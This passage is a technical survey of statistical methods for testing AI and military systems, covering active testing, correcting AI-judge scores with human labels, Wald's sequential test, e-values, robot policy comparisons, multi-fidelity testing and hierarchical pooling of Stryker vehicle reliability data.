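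Neyman allocation uses the error rates that the test is meant to find, so testers can take rough values from a pilot or an earlier version of the system. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every stratum gets at least one label, the tester samples at random within each stratum, and the stratum weights are right.

### Choosing informative items

Active testing uses a surrogate, usually a cheaper AI model than the one under test, to predict which items will be most informative. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, label items with a probability proportional to the error that the surrogate expects. They then reweight the results so that the deliberate focus on hard items does not bias the average. If *N* is the number of items, *M* is the number of labels and *q* is the probability of picking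 the chosen item at step *m*, its weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

If every remaining item is equally likely to be picked, q = 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. An item that is twice as likely as average to be picked gets a weight of about one-half if the tester labels only a small part of the pool.

On four text-classification tasks, this method lowered the error in estimating a model's performance by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. It failed in one case because it kept selecting items where a confident model disagreed with a wrong label. Of the 45 worst items, 75% were mislabeled. The tests mostly used Llama 2, a model from 2023, on tasks with a few fixed answers.

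Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted this weighting to models that write out their answers and found that it did no better than random sampling. The problem is items that are easy for the surrogate but that the tested model gets wrong. An item picked with a tenth of the average probability counts about ten times as much as an average one, so a few such errors can dominate the estimate.

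They therefore used the surrogate only to group questions into strata and divide the labels among them. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and questions on which its answers vary more go into higher strata. An approximate Neyman rule sets the number of labels in each of the five strata, and the tester picks questions at random within each one. If the surrogate is wrong about which questions are hard, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

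On four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy. For GPT-5.4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels instead of 30. In a comparison on one benchmark, the squared error was 91% of that of random sampling with proportional allocation, 84% with the approximate Neyman rule, and 83% with Neyman allocation using the true standard deviations. Each figure has a random error of about 3 percentage points, so the last two are effectively equal.

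All the questions had answers that software could check. Open-ended answers would be harder, because graders may disagree about them.

### Correcting cheap labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference starts from cheap labels for every item, often from an AI judge, which is a language model that grades outputs. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between two answers in only 68% of comparisons, though some of the mismatch may be because people disagree with each other. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that a small set of human labels avoids the judge's bias but gives a noisy estimate. Using the judge alone gives a precise estimate that may be wrong.

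In its basic form, the method adds the two together:

estimate = average judge score on all items + average of (human score − judge score) on the human-labelled items

The second term measures the judge's bias. For this to work, testers must choose the items for human labelling at random. They must also tune the judge on separate data, or its measured bias will be too small. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge's scores get.

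Arawjo demonstrates the method on simulated data, so the true answer is known. A student adds plain-writing rules to an interview coach that gives written feedback, and an AI judge scores both versions out of 25 on 60 practice sessions. The rules improve the feedback by 1.5 points, but they also shorten it, and the judge gives longer text higher scores. The new version is 0.08 points worse by the judge's scores (interval −1.15 to 0.98). It is 1.43 points better (interval 0.53 to 2.32) after correction with human scores for 15 sessions in each version. The judge had appeared trustworthy because its agreement with the human scores was 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

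How much a judge helps depends on ρ, its correlation with human scores. With *n* human labels among *N* items, the result is about as precise as one from

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

human labels alone. If n = 50 and N = 1,000, a judge with ρ² = 0.4 makes the 50 labels worth about 81, and one with ρ² = 0.2 makes them worth about 62. Arawjo's simulations found gains as small as 6% at ρ² = 0.2, and Arawjo advises against using a judge below that level.

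In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) combine this correction with active testing. They buy expensive labels more often where the cheap rater is uncertain. If an item had a one-in-five chance of getting an expensive label and gets one, they count the gap between its cheap and expensive ratings five times. To estimate how often people would prefer one chatbot to another, they needed only about 40% of the usual budget. However, both raters in that experiment were AI models, and the cheap one had been trained to imitate the expensive one. On a question-answering task with human labels, choosing items by uncertainty did little better than labelling a fixed share at random.

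They also show that a cheap rater is useless if its average squared error is too close to the variance of the expensive ratings. This is a serious limit for reliable systems. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, the variance of a right-or-wrong label is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A judge that mislabels 6% of outputs has an average squared error of 0.06, which is higher than that variance, so it is no help in this form.

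Most of these methods assume that testers choose items without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to rankings in which earlier results influence which models are compared next.

### When a representative sample misleads

Every estimate above depends on each stratum's share of use. Suppose the rarest stratum in the three-stratum example grows from 5% to 10% of use and the most common shrinks from 80% to 75%. The true error rate rises from 4.6% to 6.0%, but a tester using the old shares will still report 4.6% on average. This 1.4-point gap is about two and a half times the standard error under Neyman allocation, and labelling more cases will not reduce it. If the tester kept separate results for each stratum, and the error rates within strata have not changed, they can correct the estimate just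 by reweighting those results with the new shares.

A stratum's average can also hide variation within it. Suppose the system fails in 2% of cases in the most common stratum, but in every case with low sun, which makes up 1% of the stratum. It then fails in about 1% of the remaining cases. The 2% average is correct, but it greatly understates the risk to a user driving into a low sun. Of the 623 labeled cases in this stratum, about 12 would be failures and about six of those would involve low sun, so reading through the failures might reveal the problem.

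An average can hide a system's poor performance for one group. Wiesbrock describes a train that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If each group makes up half of the population, the average is almost exactly at the limit, even though people with dark skin face 200 times the risk. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group and drawing a separate test sample for each. This roughly doubles the number of cases in a test that already needs more than 3 billion.

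Rare and severe failures are also a problem, because an error rate counts a fatal mistake the same as a trivial one. If a fatal mistake occurs once in 10,000 uses, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Testers of self-driving cars therefore create dangerous situations on purpose and then weight the results.

### Estimating an average and mapping the envelope

A sample that is good for estimating average error can be poor for mapping the operating envelope, the set of conditions in which the system performs acceptably. Labels improve the estimate of average error most in conditions that are common and have variable results. To map the envelope, labels are most useful where it is hard to tell whether performance is acceptable, however rare those conditions are in use.

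Suppose a condition belongs in the envelope if its error rate is below 12%. In the three-stratum example, 50 labels are enough to show that the most common stratum, at 2%, belongs, and another 50 that the rarest, at 30%, does not. The middle stratum is only 2 points below the limit, so it needs about 900 labels for a standard error of 1 point. This allocation also uses 1,000 labels, but the standard error of the overall rate is now 1.6 points, nearly three times as large as with Neyman allocation. Without weights, the estimated overall error rate would be 10.6% instead of 4.6%.

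Wiesbrock criticises combinatorial testing, which includes every pair or triple of conditions in at least one test, because its results do not reflect how often each combination occurs in use. The objection is fair when testers quote the raw pass rate as accuracy in use, but it does not apply when they want to find out which combinations cause failures. Weighting the results by frequency of use can't fully correct the pass rate, because when there are many factors, the test set leaves out most combinations of all of them. Testers who want both to find the combinations that cause failures and to estimate accuracy in use should set aside a random sample from real use before the search begins.

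## Deciding when to stop an acceptance test

In an acceptance test, a buyer decides from trial results whether to take a system into service. Suppose a buyer wants a weapon that hits 90% of the time and considers 80% unacceptable. The buyer will tolerate a 10% risk of rejecting a 90% weapon and a 10% risk of accepting an 80% one. Wiesbrock's second formula then gives a test length of 81 trials. If the first four all miss, the other 77 will probably be wasted. Faced with this problem in a wartime test of anti-aircraft gunnery, a US Navy captain asked for a rule, fixed in advance, for ending such a test early. Abraham Wald answered with the sequential probability ratio test.

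### Wald's test

After each trial, the tester divides the probability of the results so far at a 90% hit rate by their probability at 80%. With *h* hits and *m* misses, this likelihood ratio is

Λ = (0.9/0.8)ʰ × (0.1/0.2)ᵐ

The tester accepts the weapon once Λ reaches an upper boundary A, rejects it once Λ falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise runs another trial.

The boundaries follow from the two risks. Let α be the risk of accepting an 80% weapon and β the risk of rejecting a 90% one. Every sequence of results that ends in acceptance is at least A times as probable at 90% as at 80%. Adding up all those sequences gives a total probability of 1 − β at 90% and α at 80%, so 1 − β ≥ Aα. The same reasoning for rejection gives β ≤ B(1 − α). Wald therefore set

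A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

With both target risks at 10%, A is 9 and B is 1/9. The ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it, so the actual risks differ a little from the targets. Neither actual risk can exceed 11.1%, and their sum can't exceed 20%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running total. A hit adds ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.118 and a miss subtracts ln 2 = 0.693, with the boundaries at +2.197 for acceptance and −2.197 for rejection. A weapon can be accepted after 19 straight hits at the earliest, or rejected after four straight misses. Each miss cancels almost six hits, so a weapon with one miss needs 25 hits to be accepted, and one with two misses needs 31.

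Wald's approximations give an average length of 48 trials for a 90% weapon and 40 for an 80% one, compared with 81 for the fixed test. The true averages are a few trials higher because the approximations ignore overshoot at the boundaries. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error risks has a lower average at either of those two rates. At a true rate of about 85.5%, where the evidence from hits and misses balances out, the average rises to about 60. A single test can run well past 81 trials, and the rule sets no upper limit.

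### Checking a fixed test too often

Checking the results partway through a fixed-length test can save trials, but it can also push the chance of accepting an 80% weapon over the 10% limit. If the rule is at least 19 hits in 20 trials, an 80% weapon passes 6.9% of the time. If the rule is at least 36 hits in 40, it passes 7.6% of the time. Either rule alone is within the limit. But a tester who accepts the weapon after 20 trials if it has at least 19 hits, and otherwise continues to 40 and applies the second rule, will accept an 80% weapon 11.4% of the time, because it has two chances to pass by luck.

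The chance of a false positive rises with each additional look at the data. The following figures are for a two-sided test at the 5% level, with equal amounts of data between looks and no real difference.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

If each look at the data uses a 5% cutoff, the chance of a false positive approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit. Wald's test avoids this because its boundaries account for a look after every trial. Group sequential tests, common in clinical trials, divide the false positive risk among a few planned looks. With two looks, a cutoff of about 2.9% at each brings the overall false positive rate back to 5%.

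### Sequential tests in US defence testing

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon's operational test office, found that the Pentagon had made little recent use of sequential analysis despite its military origin (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, *A Review of Sequential Analysis*, 2020). One exception is armour testing, where testers use the result of each shot to choose the next when estimating how often a projectile will get through. The military's handbook on reliability testing also offers a version of Wald's test, which saves the most time when a system is much better or much worse than required.

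The institute then proposed a procedure for operational tests. Medlin, Ahrens and colleagues evaluated it in simulations and then applied it to a defence test in *Case Study on Applying Sequential Analyses in Operational Testing* (2021). One example is a radar that must detect incoming projectiles, where the failure rate is the share it misses. The simulations set both error risks at 20% and compared Wald's test with a fixed-length test of the same hypotheses. Medlin and colleagues concluded that wider use of sequential analysis could save money and test time, but operational testers would first have to solve several practical problems.

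Operational tests seldom measure only one rate, because testers also want to know how range, weather and other factors affect performance. Checking many effects, as in the radar trial, raises the risk of finding one that isn't real, even if testers analyze the data only once, and repeated analyses raise it further. Wald's test controls this risk only for a single comparison between two stated rates.

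Early stopping also distorts the measured hit rate. A weapon that passes after 19 straight hits has a measured rate of 100%, but a weapon with a true rate of 90% has a 14% chance of hitting 19 times in a row. The buyer can rely on the decision to accept but shouldn't use the raw percentage to predict performance in service.

### Evidence that stays valid at any stopping time

Wald's guarantee assumes that the tester follows the rule until the result reaches one of the boundaries. Real tests also stop because the money runs out or a commander needs the aircraft back. Statisticians have developed methods that remain valid whatever the reason for stopping. These methods are built on the e-value, a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

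An e-value works like the winnings from a fair bet. Suppose a tester bets $1 against the hypothesis that a weapon's hit rate is 80% or lower. Each hit multiplies the money by 1.125 and each miss halves it. At a true rate of 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the tester breaks even on average, and at lower rates the tester loses. If the money reaches $10, that is strong evidence against the hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $10 if the hypothesis is true is at most 1 in 10, because otherwise a gambler could stop at $10 and make an average profit from a fair game. To limit the risk of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis to α, the tester sets the threshold at 1/α times the starting stake.

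The multipliers, 1.125 and 0.5, are the same as in Wald's test, but the upper threshold is 10 instead of 9, so the earliest acceptance takes 20 straight hits instead of 19. With no lower boundary, the tester can stop at any time or add unplanned trials without raising the risk of a false acceptance.

This flexibility reduces the test's power. With 81 trials, the fixed test accepts a 90% weapon about 90% of the time. The betting test accepts it 75% of the time if testing is limited to 81 trials. Within that limit, its chance of accepting an 80% weapon is only 7%. The other 3 points of the permitted 10% risk are reserved for later trials that may never take place.

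A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every trial, with a 95% probability that all of the intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has its stated reliability only at one sample size chosen in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences for evaluators who want to stop as soon as a model's score is precise enough. The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider than ordinary ones. For 90 hits in 100 trials, a standard interval runs from 83% to 94%, while one common type of confidence sequence runs from 77% to 97% and would need about 300 trials to match the standard interval's width.

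A tester who knows roughly how long the test will be can avoid some of this loss. Spotify's *sequential tests*, a guide to the company's software for online experiments, recommends group sequential tests whenever the user can reasonably estimate the final sample size, because they tend to have more power.

### Comparing robots

Robot developers have a similar problem to weapons testers because someone has to reset the scene by hand after each trial. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed STEP, a sequential test for comparing two policies, the programs that control a robot. The user sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the permitted risk of a false positive over them. In simulations, STEP and two existing sequential methods stayed within a 5% false positive limit, while a standard fixed-length test applied after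 every trial exceeded it.

They then replayed results from real robots. One policy folded a towel successfully in 56% of 50 trials, and a more thoroughly trained version did so in 92%. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 trials of each. But when two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, STEP reached no decision. If those were the true rates, STEP would need a limit of about 500 trials to reach a confident answer, roughly ten times what robotics researchers usually run.

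The same study shows that keeping a test valid at any stopping time can require more trials when the two policies' success rates are close. In a simulated task with success rates of 40% and 56%, an anytime-valid test needed 192 trials of each policy and STEP needed 131. When the gap was large, as in one task with rates of 28% and 80%, the anytime-valid test needed slightly fewer trials than STEP, 7 compared with 8.

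A later method, N-SCORE, uses bets to compare policies on partial credit, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start the evidence at 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiply it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, from 0 to 1. The stake ξ is also between 0 and 1, and the method sets it from earlier results before each pair of trials. If the new policy is no better, the average multiplier is at most 1. At 5% risk, the tester declares the new policy better when the evidence reaches 20. (Their theorem states the guarantee backwards, as the chance that the new policy is no better given that the test says it is. What the method limits is the chance of declaring it better when it is not.)

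They replayed ten comparisons from an earlier robot study, counting trials of both policies.

| | Fixed length | STEP with pass/fail scores | N-SCORE with partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five tasks on real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

Partial credit saved trials for the same reason that detection range was more useful than pass/fail scores in the radar trial. But it changes the claim being tested, because a policy that completes more steps on average doesn't necessarily finish the task more often. On two of the real tasks, N-SCORE found a difference in partial credit but STEP found none in success rate. The savings also depend on the fixed test length used for comparison. On real robots this was 50 trials per policy, a number Snyder and colleagues call arbitrary.

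Ranking many systems takes more evidence. Ten policies make 45 pairs, and dividing a 5% risk of error equally leaves about 0.1% for each. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) transfers the risk allotted to a settled pair to the pairs still undecided, and runs more trials of policies that are hard to separate. It needed up to 50% fewer trials on real robots than other methods with similar guarantees. The reduction can be much larger when comparisons are easy. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used results from 395 language models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Identifying the top three models took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were obviously too weak. Among the 20 highest-scoring models, it took 31%.

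### Stopping when another trial costs more than it is worth

The methods above stop testing when the risk of error is low enough, regardless of the cost of a trial or the consequences of a mistake. In *Experimental Design for Operational Utility* (Ferry, 2023), a study funded by the Pentagon's operational test office, a tester instead stops when the expected benefit of more testing falls below its cost. Optimal learning uses the same principle to choose measurements, and the study also uses it to decide when to accept or reject a system.

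Ferry's example is a system that either hits or misses, with at most 100 trials. The tester begins with a beta prior worth 10 hits and 2.5 misses, so the expected hit rate is 80%. An acceptance utility U states how much better it would be to accept the system than to reject it, given what the tester knows, and rejection has a value of zero. Ferry compares three versions:

- The compliance utility is 20 if the tester is at least 95% sure that the hit rate exceeds 80%, and −10 otherwise.
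- The short-term utility rises smoothly with the estimated hit rate, from −10 for a system that never hits to 50 for one that always does. It assumes that commanders will use the test estimate to decide which missions suit the system.
- The long-term utility averages the same curve over all the hit rates that are still plausible. It assumes that commanders will learn the true rate in service, so testing matters only for the decision to accept or reject.

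Ferry finds the best decision by working backwards. After the last permitted trial, the tester accepts if U is positive and rejects if it is negative. Before that, another trial is worth

−c + p̄ × (best value after a hit) + (1 − p̄) × (best value after a miss)

where *c* is the cost of the trial and p̄ is the current estimate of the hit rate. The tester compares this figure with U and with zero and takes the best of the three. Repeating the calculation back to the start gives a decision for every possible count of hits and misses.

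A simpler utility shows why the tester has to look more than one trial ahead. Let U = 100 × (p̄ − 0.8), and suppose that four straight hits have raised the estimate to 14/16.5, or 84.8%. Accepting now is worth 4.85. If one trial remains, it has no value, because even a miss would only lower the estimate to 80%, where accepting and rejecting are equally good. If each trial lowers utility by 0.1, the tester should accept at once. If two trials remain, the tester can run the first and use the second only after a miss. The second trial would then have an 80% chance of a hit, which would make accepting worth 1.08, so the trial is worth 0.86 − 0.1 = 0.76. The first trial has a 15% chance of a miss, so the option of a second trial adds 0.116 to its value. That slightly exceeds the 0.1 lost by running the first trial, so the tester should continue.

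In Ferry's results, the tester rejects the system after 5 hits and 20 misses under all three utilities. After 70 hits and 5 misses, with trials costing 0.01 each, the tester accepts the system under the compliance and long-term utilities, but keeps testing under the short-term utility because a more precise estimate would help commanders use the system. Making trials ten times as expensive greatly reduces testing under the short-term and long-term utilities, but only modestly under the compliance utility. Crossing the compliance threshold raises the value from 0, for a system the tester would reject, to 20, so the tester will keep testing for even a small chance of a long run of hits. Ferry argues that such a sharp distinction between barely passing and barely failing can waste money on testing.

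Stopping by value sets no fixed limit on the risk of accepting a bad system. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the same data however often the tester checks the results, but that answer depends on the prior, and each extra check gives a weak system another chance to pass. Suppose the tester initially treats all hit rates as equally likely and accepts the system once there is a 95% probability that its hit rate is above 80%. A system with a true rate of exactly 80% has a 5.5% chance of passing at the first opportunity, after 13 straight hits, and can still pass later if it doesn't pass then.

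The choice of stopping rule depends partly on who has to trust the result. A test team choosing between prototypes can estimate the loss from its own mistakes, so stopping when another trial is no longer worthwhile makes good use of its budget. A buyer judging a contractor's product may prefer a fixed error rate, because the two sides would probably disagree about the prior and the value of the system. Ferry accepts that testers would need new ways to turn stakeholders' priorities into a utility. Testers can also combine the two approaches, using Ferry's calculation to decide whether to run another trial and accepting the system only if an e-value reaches its threshold.

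### Obstacles on the test range

In formal test plans, the US military fixes the number of runs, their conditions and their resources early. Wojton and colleagues list this as a major obstacle to sequential testing. If a programme has already paid for three weeks on a range, stopping after one week may save little. The military's reliability handbook advises planners to budget for the longest test they would allow, not the average one. Setting a maximum changes the error risks of Wald's sequential test, so the plan must state what happens if the test reaches the limit without a decision.

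Scoring can be slower than testing. If analysts need two days to decide whether each shot was a hit and the crew fires ten shots a day, testers can't apply Wald's rule after every shot, but they can apply it after every tenth result. The earliest possible acceptance is then delayed only from 19 trials to 20, but the earliest possible rejection is delayed from 4 to 10.

The parties may also disagree about a result, for example when a contractor blames a miss on the crew. In the weapon example, changing one miss to a hit raises the log ratio by 0.811, about as much as seven additional hits. Near a boundary, one disputed shot can decide the outcome, and the parties know which outcome each ruling would produce. Testers can reduce this problem by agreeing on scoring rules beforehand and hiding the running total from the scorers. Clinical trials often have a separate monitoring committee that reviews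 the evidence and recommends whether to continue.

A short test may also cover too few conditions. Wald's calculation assumes that trials are independent and have the same chance of success. If the crew fires its first 19 shots by day at short range, the weapon may pass without being fired at night. Choosing the conditions at random for each shot makes the overall rate meaningful, but 19 shots still can't show how the weapon performs in each of 48 combinations. Testers who need to map the operating envelope should require a minimum number of trials in each important condition before the test can stop early.

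Software updates during a test cause a similar problem. Suppose a system has 18 straight hits, one short of acceptance, when its developer installs an update that lowers the true hit rate to 70%. The new version then has a 70% chance of passing on its first trial, even though the other 18 hits came from the old version. Restarting the test avoids this but discards 18 trials. Ferry's prior compromises by counting each trial from an imagined earlier round as three-quarters of a new one, to allow for changes in the system and the test conditions.

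## Combining simulation, development and field tests

Developers usually run a system many times in simulators and laboratories before it reaches a field trial. Those results are cheaper but less realistic than field results, so a tester has to decide how much they should count. Ferry's figure of three-quarters was only an assumption. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes what a more systematic approach would need, using the example of a detector that finds adversary targets in drone video.

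### Levels of realism in a target detector

The detector combines a neural network that finds people and vehicles in each frame, a tracking program that follows them from frame to frame, and a mapping step that converts their positions in the frame to positions on the ground. The article describes tests that differ in fidelity, meaning how accurately each test represents the system and its surroundings.

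| Purpose | Lower fidelity | Higher fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and tracking people | The same video, blurred by software | Original video |
| Finding and tracking vehicles | A drone with a low-resolution camera | A drone with higher resolution and better viewing angles |
| Comparing simulated and real combat | Video-game footage | Combat footage |

Seif and colleagues give no cost or error figures for these levels. A later talk, *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Seif, Yang and colleagues, 2024), sketches the general pattern, in which cost rises with fidelity and error falls. The error can go in either direction, so a tester can't assume that low-fidelity results are optimistic. A detector will probably do worse on blurred video than on the original, but it may do better on clean video-game scenes than in real combat.

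Testers also differ in how much they know about the system. The team trained the people detector itself, so it knew the training data and the network's parameters. The vehicle detector came already trained on a public image collection too large for the team to inspect fully. Military testers often know even less, because contractors keep their training data private. The article recommends that contractors share summaries instead, such as a map of where in the frame the detector misses or misplaces targets. In the example, most of these errors were near the edges, so a field tester would want some targets there.

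The article calls for methods that relate results at one level to results at another, but it doesn't apply one to the detector. In robotics, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried a simple method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They recreated a small number of real robot trials in a simulator, measured the average difference between the paired results, and used it to correct the average of many more simulations, just as testers correct an AI judge with a few human labels. This reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. By the formula for AI judges, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.5 between simulated and real results. In another case, the simulator was too unrealistic to help. A tester could apply this method to the target detector by flying both drones over the same scenes.

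### Choosing between a cheap test and a realistic one

The talk by Seif and colleagues, most of them at Purdue University, proposes choosing each test by its cost and by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the requirements. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If P is the tester's probability that the system meets a requirement, the entropy in bits is

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

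Entropy is 1 when P is 50% and falls to 0 when the tester is certain either way. At 75% it is 0.81, and at 95% it is 0.29. The expected information gain of a test is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the test, weighted by the probability of each result. Statisticians who design experiments with Bayesian methods typically try to maximise this quantity, according to *A Multi-fidelity Estimator of the Expected Information Gain* (Coons and Huan, 2025). For nonlinear models they have to estimate it numerically, which can take a lot of computing.

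Suppose the target detector is required to work in rain, and the tester initially puts the probability that it does at 50%. A simulation and a field test might compare as follows.

| | Simulation | Field test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a correct verdict | 75% | 95% |
| Entropy after the test | 0.81 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.19 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Cost | $1,000 | $8,000 |
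| Gain per $1,000 | 0.19 bits | 0.09 bits |

The simulation is the better test to run first. The best second test depends on why the simulator makes mistakes. If each run has an independent 25% chance of a wrong verdict, four straight passes raise the tester's confidence to 98.8% and lower the entropy to just under 0.1 bits, without any field test. But a simulator that renders rain unrealistically may give the same wrong verdict every time. In the extreme case, a second run adds no information, and the tester should move to the field test, which has an expected gain of 0.56 bits after one simulated pass.

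The Purdue team tried its method on the vision system of a self-driving car in a simulated roundabout. The system's requirements included working in rain and with part of its view blocked. The cost of each test depended on the number of pixels, the weather effects and whether the software had to block part of the view. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) reports the tests needed to bring entropy below 0.1.

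| Strategy | Tests | Total computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed method | 17 | 1.61 |
| Random choice | 12 | 3.07 |
| Most detailed simulation only | 10 | 4.34 |

The proposed method needed the most tests, but most of them required few resources, so it used 63% fewer resources than testing only with the most detailed simulation. The talk reports a 41% reduction with a stricter entropy limit of 0.01.

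All of these tests were simulations, so they don't show whether the conclusions would hold for a real car. The method also needs an estimate of how likely each type of test is to reflect real performance. If that estimate is too high, entropy will fall quickly and the tester will become confident of a wrong answer. Paired real and simulated trials could provide a better estimate. The research centre recommends trying the method in a realistic acquisition programme.

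*Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Bostock, Pruitt-Kennett and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to plan test flights. Its software updates a Gaussian process during the flight and suggests manoeuvres that should reduce uncertainty most per unit of fuel. It plans a few manoeuvres ahead because the position and speed at the end of one affect how much fuel the next one uses. In a flight simulator operated by people, it reduced uncertainty more per unit of fuel than either a fixed list of manoeuvres or a rule that considered only the next one.

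### Discounting earlier results

Once the tests are done, the tester has to combine their results. A power prior gives earlier data a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

updated probability ∝ starting prior × (likelihood of earlier data)ʷ × likelihood of new data

For hits and misses with a beta prior, this means multiplying the earlier counts by *w*.

Suppose the target detector scores 90 hits and 10 misses in a simulator, then 14 hits and 6 misses in the field. With a starting prior that treats all hit rates as equally likely, three weights give these results.

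| Weight | Simulator runs count as | Estimated hit rate in the field | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | 68% | 48% to 85% |
| 0.2 | 18 hits, 2 misses | 79% | 65% to 89% |
| 1 | 90 hits, 10 misses | 86% | 79% to 92% |

When the simulator results are given full weight, the interval is narrowest but excludes the 70% rate observed in the field. If the requirement is 75%, the estimate falls short at a weight of 0 and passes at a weight of 0.2, so testers should fix the weight before they see the field results. Even a small weight pulls the estimate towards the simulator's rate, so discounting the simulator results reduces the bias they add to the estimate but doesn't remove it.

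Earlier results can instead help plan the field test without counting towards its verdict. In *Using Developmental T&E to Inform Operational T&E Decision-Based Analysis* (Singham, 2018), the tester first uses simulations to drop options unlikely to meet the requirement. The tester then sets the number of field trials from the variance of the simulated results, using the upper end of its confidence interval in case field results vary more. With 30 simulated runs, the upper end of a 95% interval is 1.8 times the measured variance, so the tester plans 80% more field trials. With 1,000 runs, the increase is only about 9%, even though the simulator is no more realistic.

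### Pooling tests of the Stryker vehicle

A hierarchical model uses the data to estimate how much test phases and versions of a system differ, so the tester doesn't have to choose a weight. In *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues applied such a model to 2003 tests of the Stryker, a US Army armoured vehicle with several variants. The Army required an average of at least 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures serious enough to take a vehicle out of service. In developmental tests, the vehicles drove 192,793 miles and had 131 aborts, or one every 1,472 miles. In a two-week operational test with representative soldiers, they drove 66,749 miles and had 68 aborts, or one every 982 miles.

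The Pentagon usually analyzes each variant separately and uses only the operational data. The commander's vehicle had one abort in 8,494 miles, so this method gives an average of 8,494 miles between aborts, although no single vehicle drove more than about 2,000. The same variant had averaged about 2,200 miles between aborts in developmental testing, and the Army had made no major changes since.

Dickinson and colleagues modelled the distance between aborts with a Weibull distribution, which allows the risk of failure to rise or fall as a vehicle goes longer without one:

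developmental distance ~ Weibull(ηⱼ, β), operational distance ~ Weibull(δηⱼ, β)

Here ηⱼ sets the typical distance for variant *j*, and β sets how the risk changes with distance. The ηⱼ values come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a variant with little data also uses data from the others. δ is the effect of moving from developmental to operational conditions, and the model applies the same δ to every variant. The estimate of δ was 0.83 (95% interval 0.53 to 1.26), which suggests that operational conditions shortened the distance between aborts by about 17%.

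| Variant | Operational aborts | Average miles between aborts, operational data only (95% interval) | Average with both phases pooled (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infantry carrier | 35 | 857 (616 to 1,230) | 1,302 (864 to 1,960) |
| Engineer vehicle | 13 | 290 (170 to 545) | 608 (344 to 1,043) |
| Reconnaissance vehicle | 2 | 2,687 (743 to 22,187) | 2,130 (1,038 to 4,185) |
| Commander's vehicle | 1 | 8,494 (1,525 to 335,495) | 2,664 (1,291 to 5,346) |
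| Medical vehicle | 0 | No estimate (lower limit 657) | 2,529 (751 to 7,245) |

Pooling made the estimates for variants with few aborts far more precise and more plausible. It also produced an estimate for the medical vehicle, which had no developmental data and no operational aborts. But for the infantry carrier, which had the most data, the interval widened and the estimate moved from below the requirement to above it.

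The assumption of a common δ partly explains this change. The infantry carrier's average fell by 46% between the two phases and the engineer vehicle's by 60%, so a common reduction of 17% raises both operational estimates. The estimates also depend on the choice of distribution. If the risk of an abort stays constant as a vehicle drives, the same data and a common δ give the infantry carrier a maximum-likelihood estimate of about 930 miles, which is below the requirement. The pooled result is therefore weak evidence that the infantry carrier met the requirement.

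Other versions of the model build in stronger assumptions. The Stryker model in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, by Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, doesn't allow operational reliability to exceed developmental reliability. Their model for an invented family of four vehicles requires reliability to improve after each round of fixes, so it shows improvement in all four, while separate analyses show it in only two. In *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*, Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the Stryker data with several methods and stressed that testers need to justify their assumptions carefully.

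The operational test office, DOT&E, already allows this kind of pooling. Its guidance document *Bayesian Methods* lists operationally relevant developmental tests as a possible source of a prior for reliability. By 2024, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center had developed software for combining test phases and planned to pilot it.

### From one model version to the next

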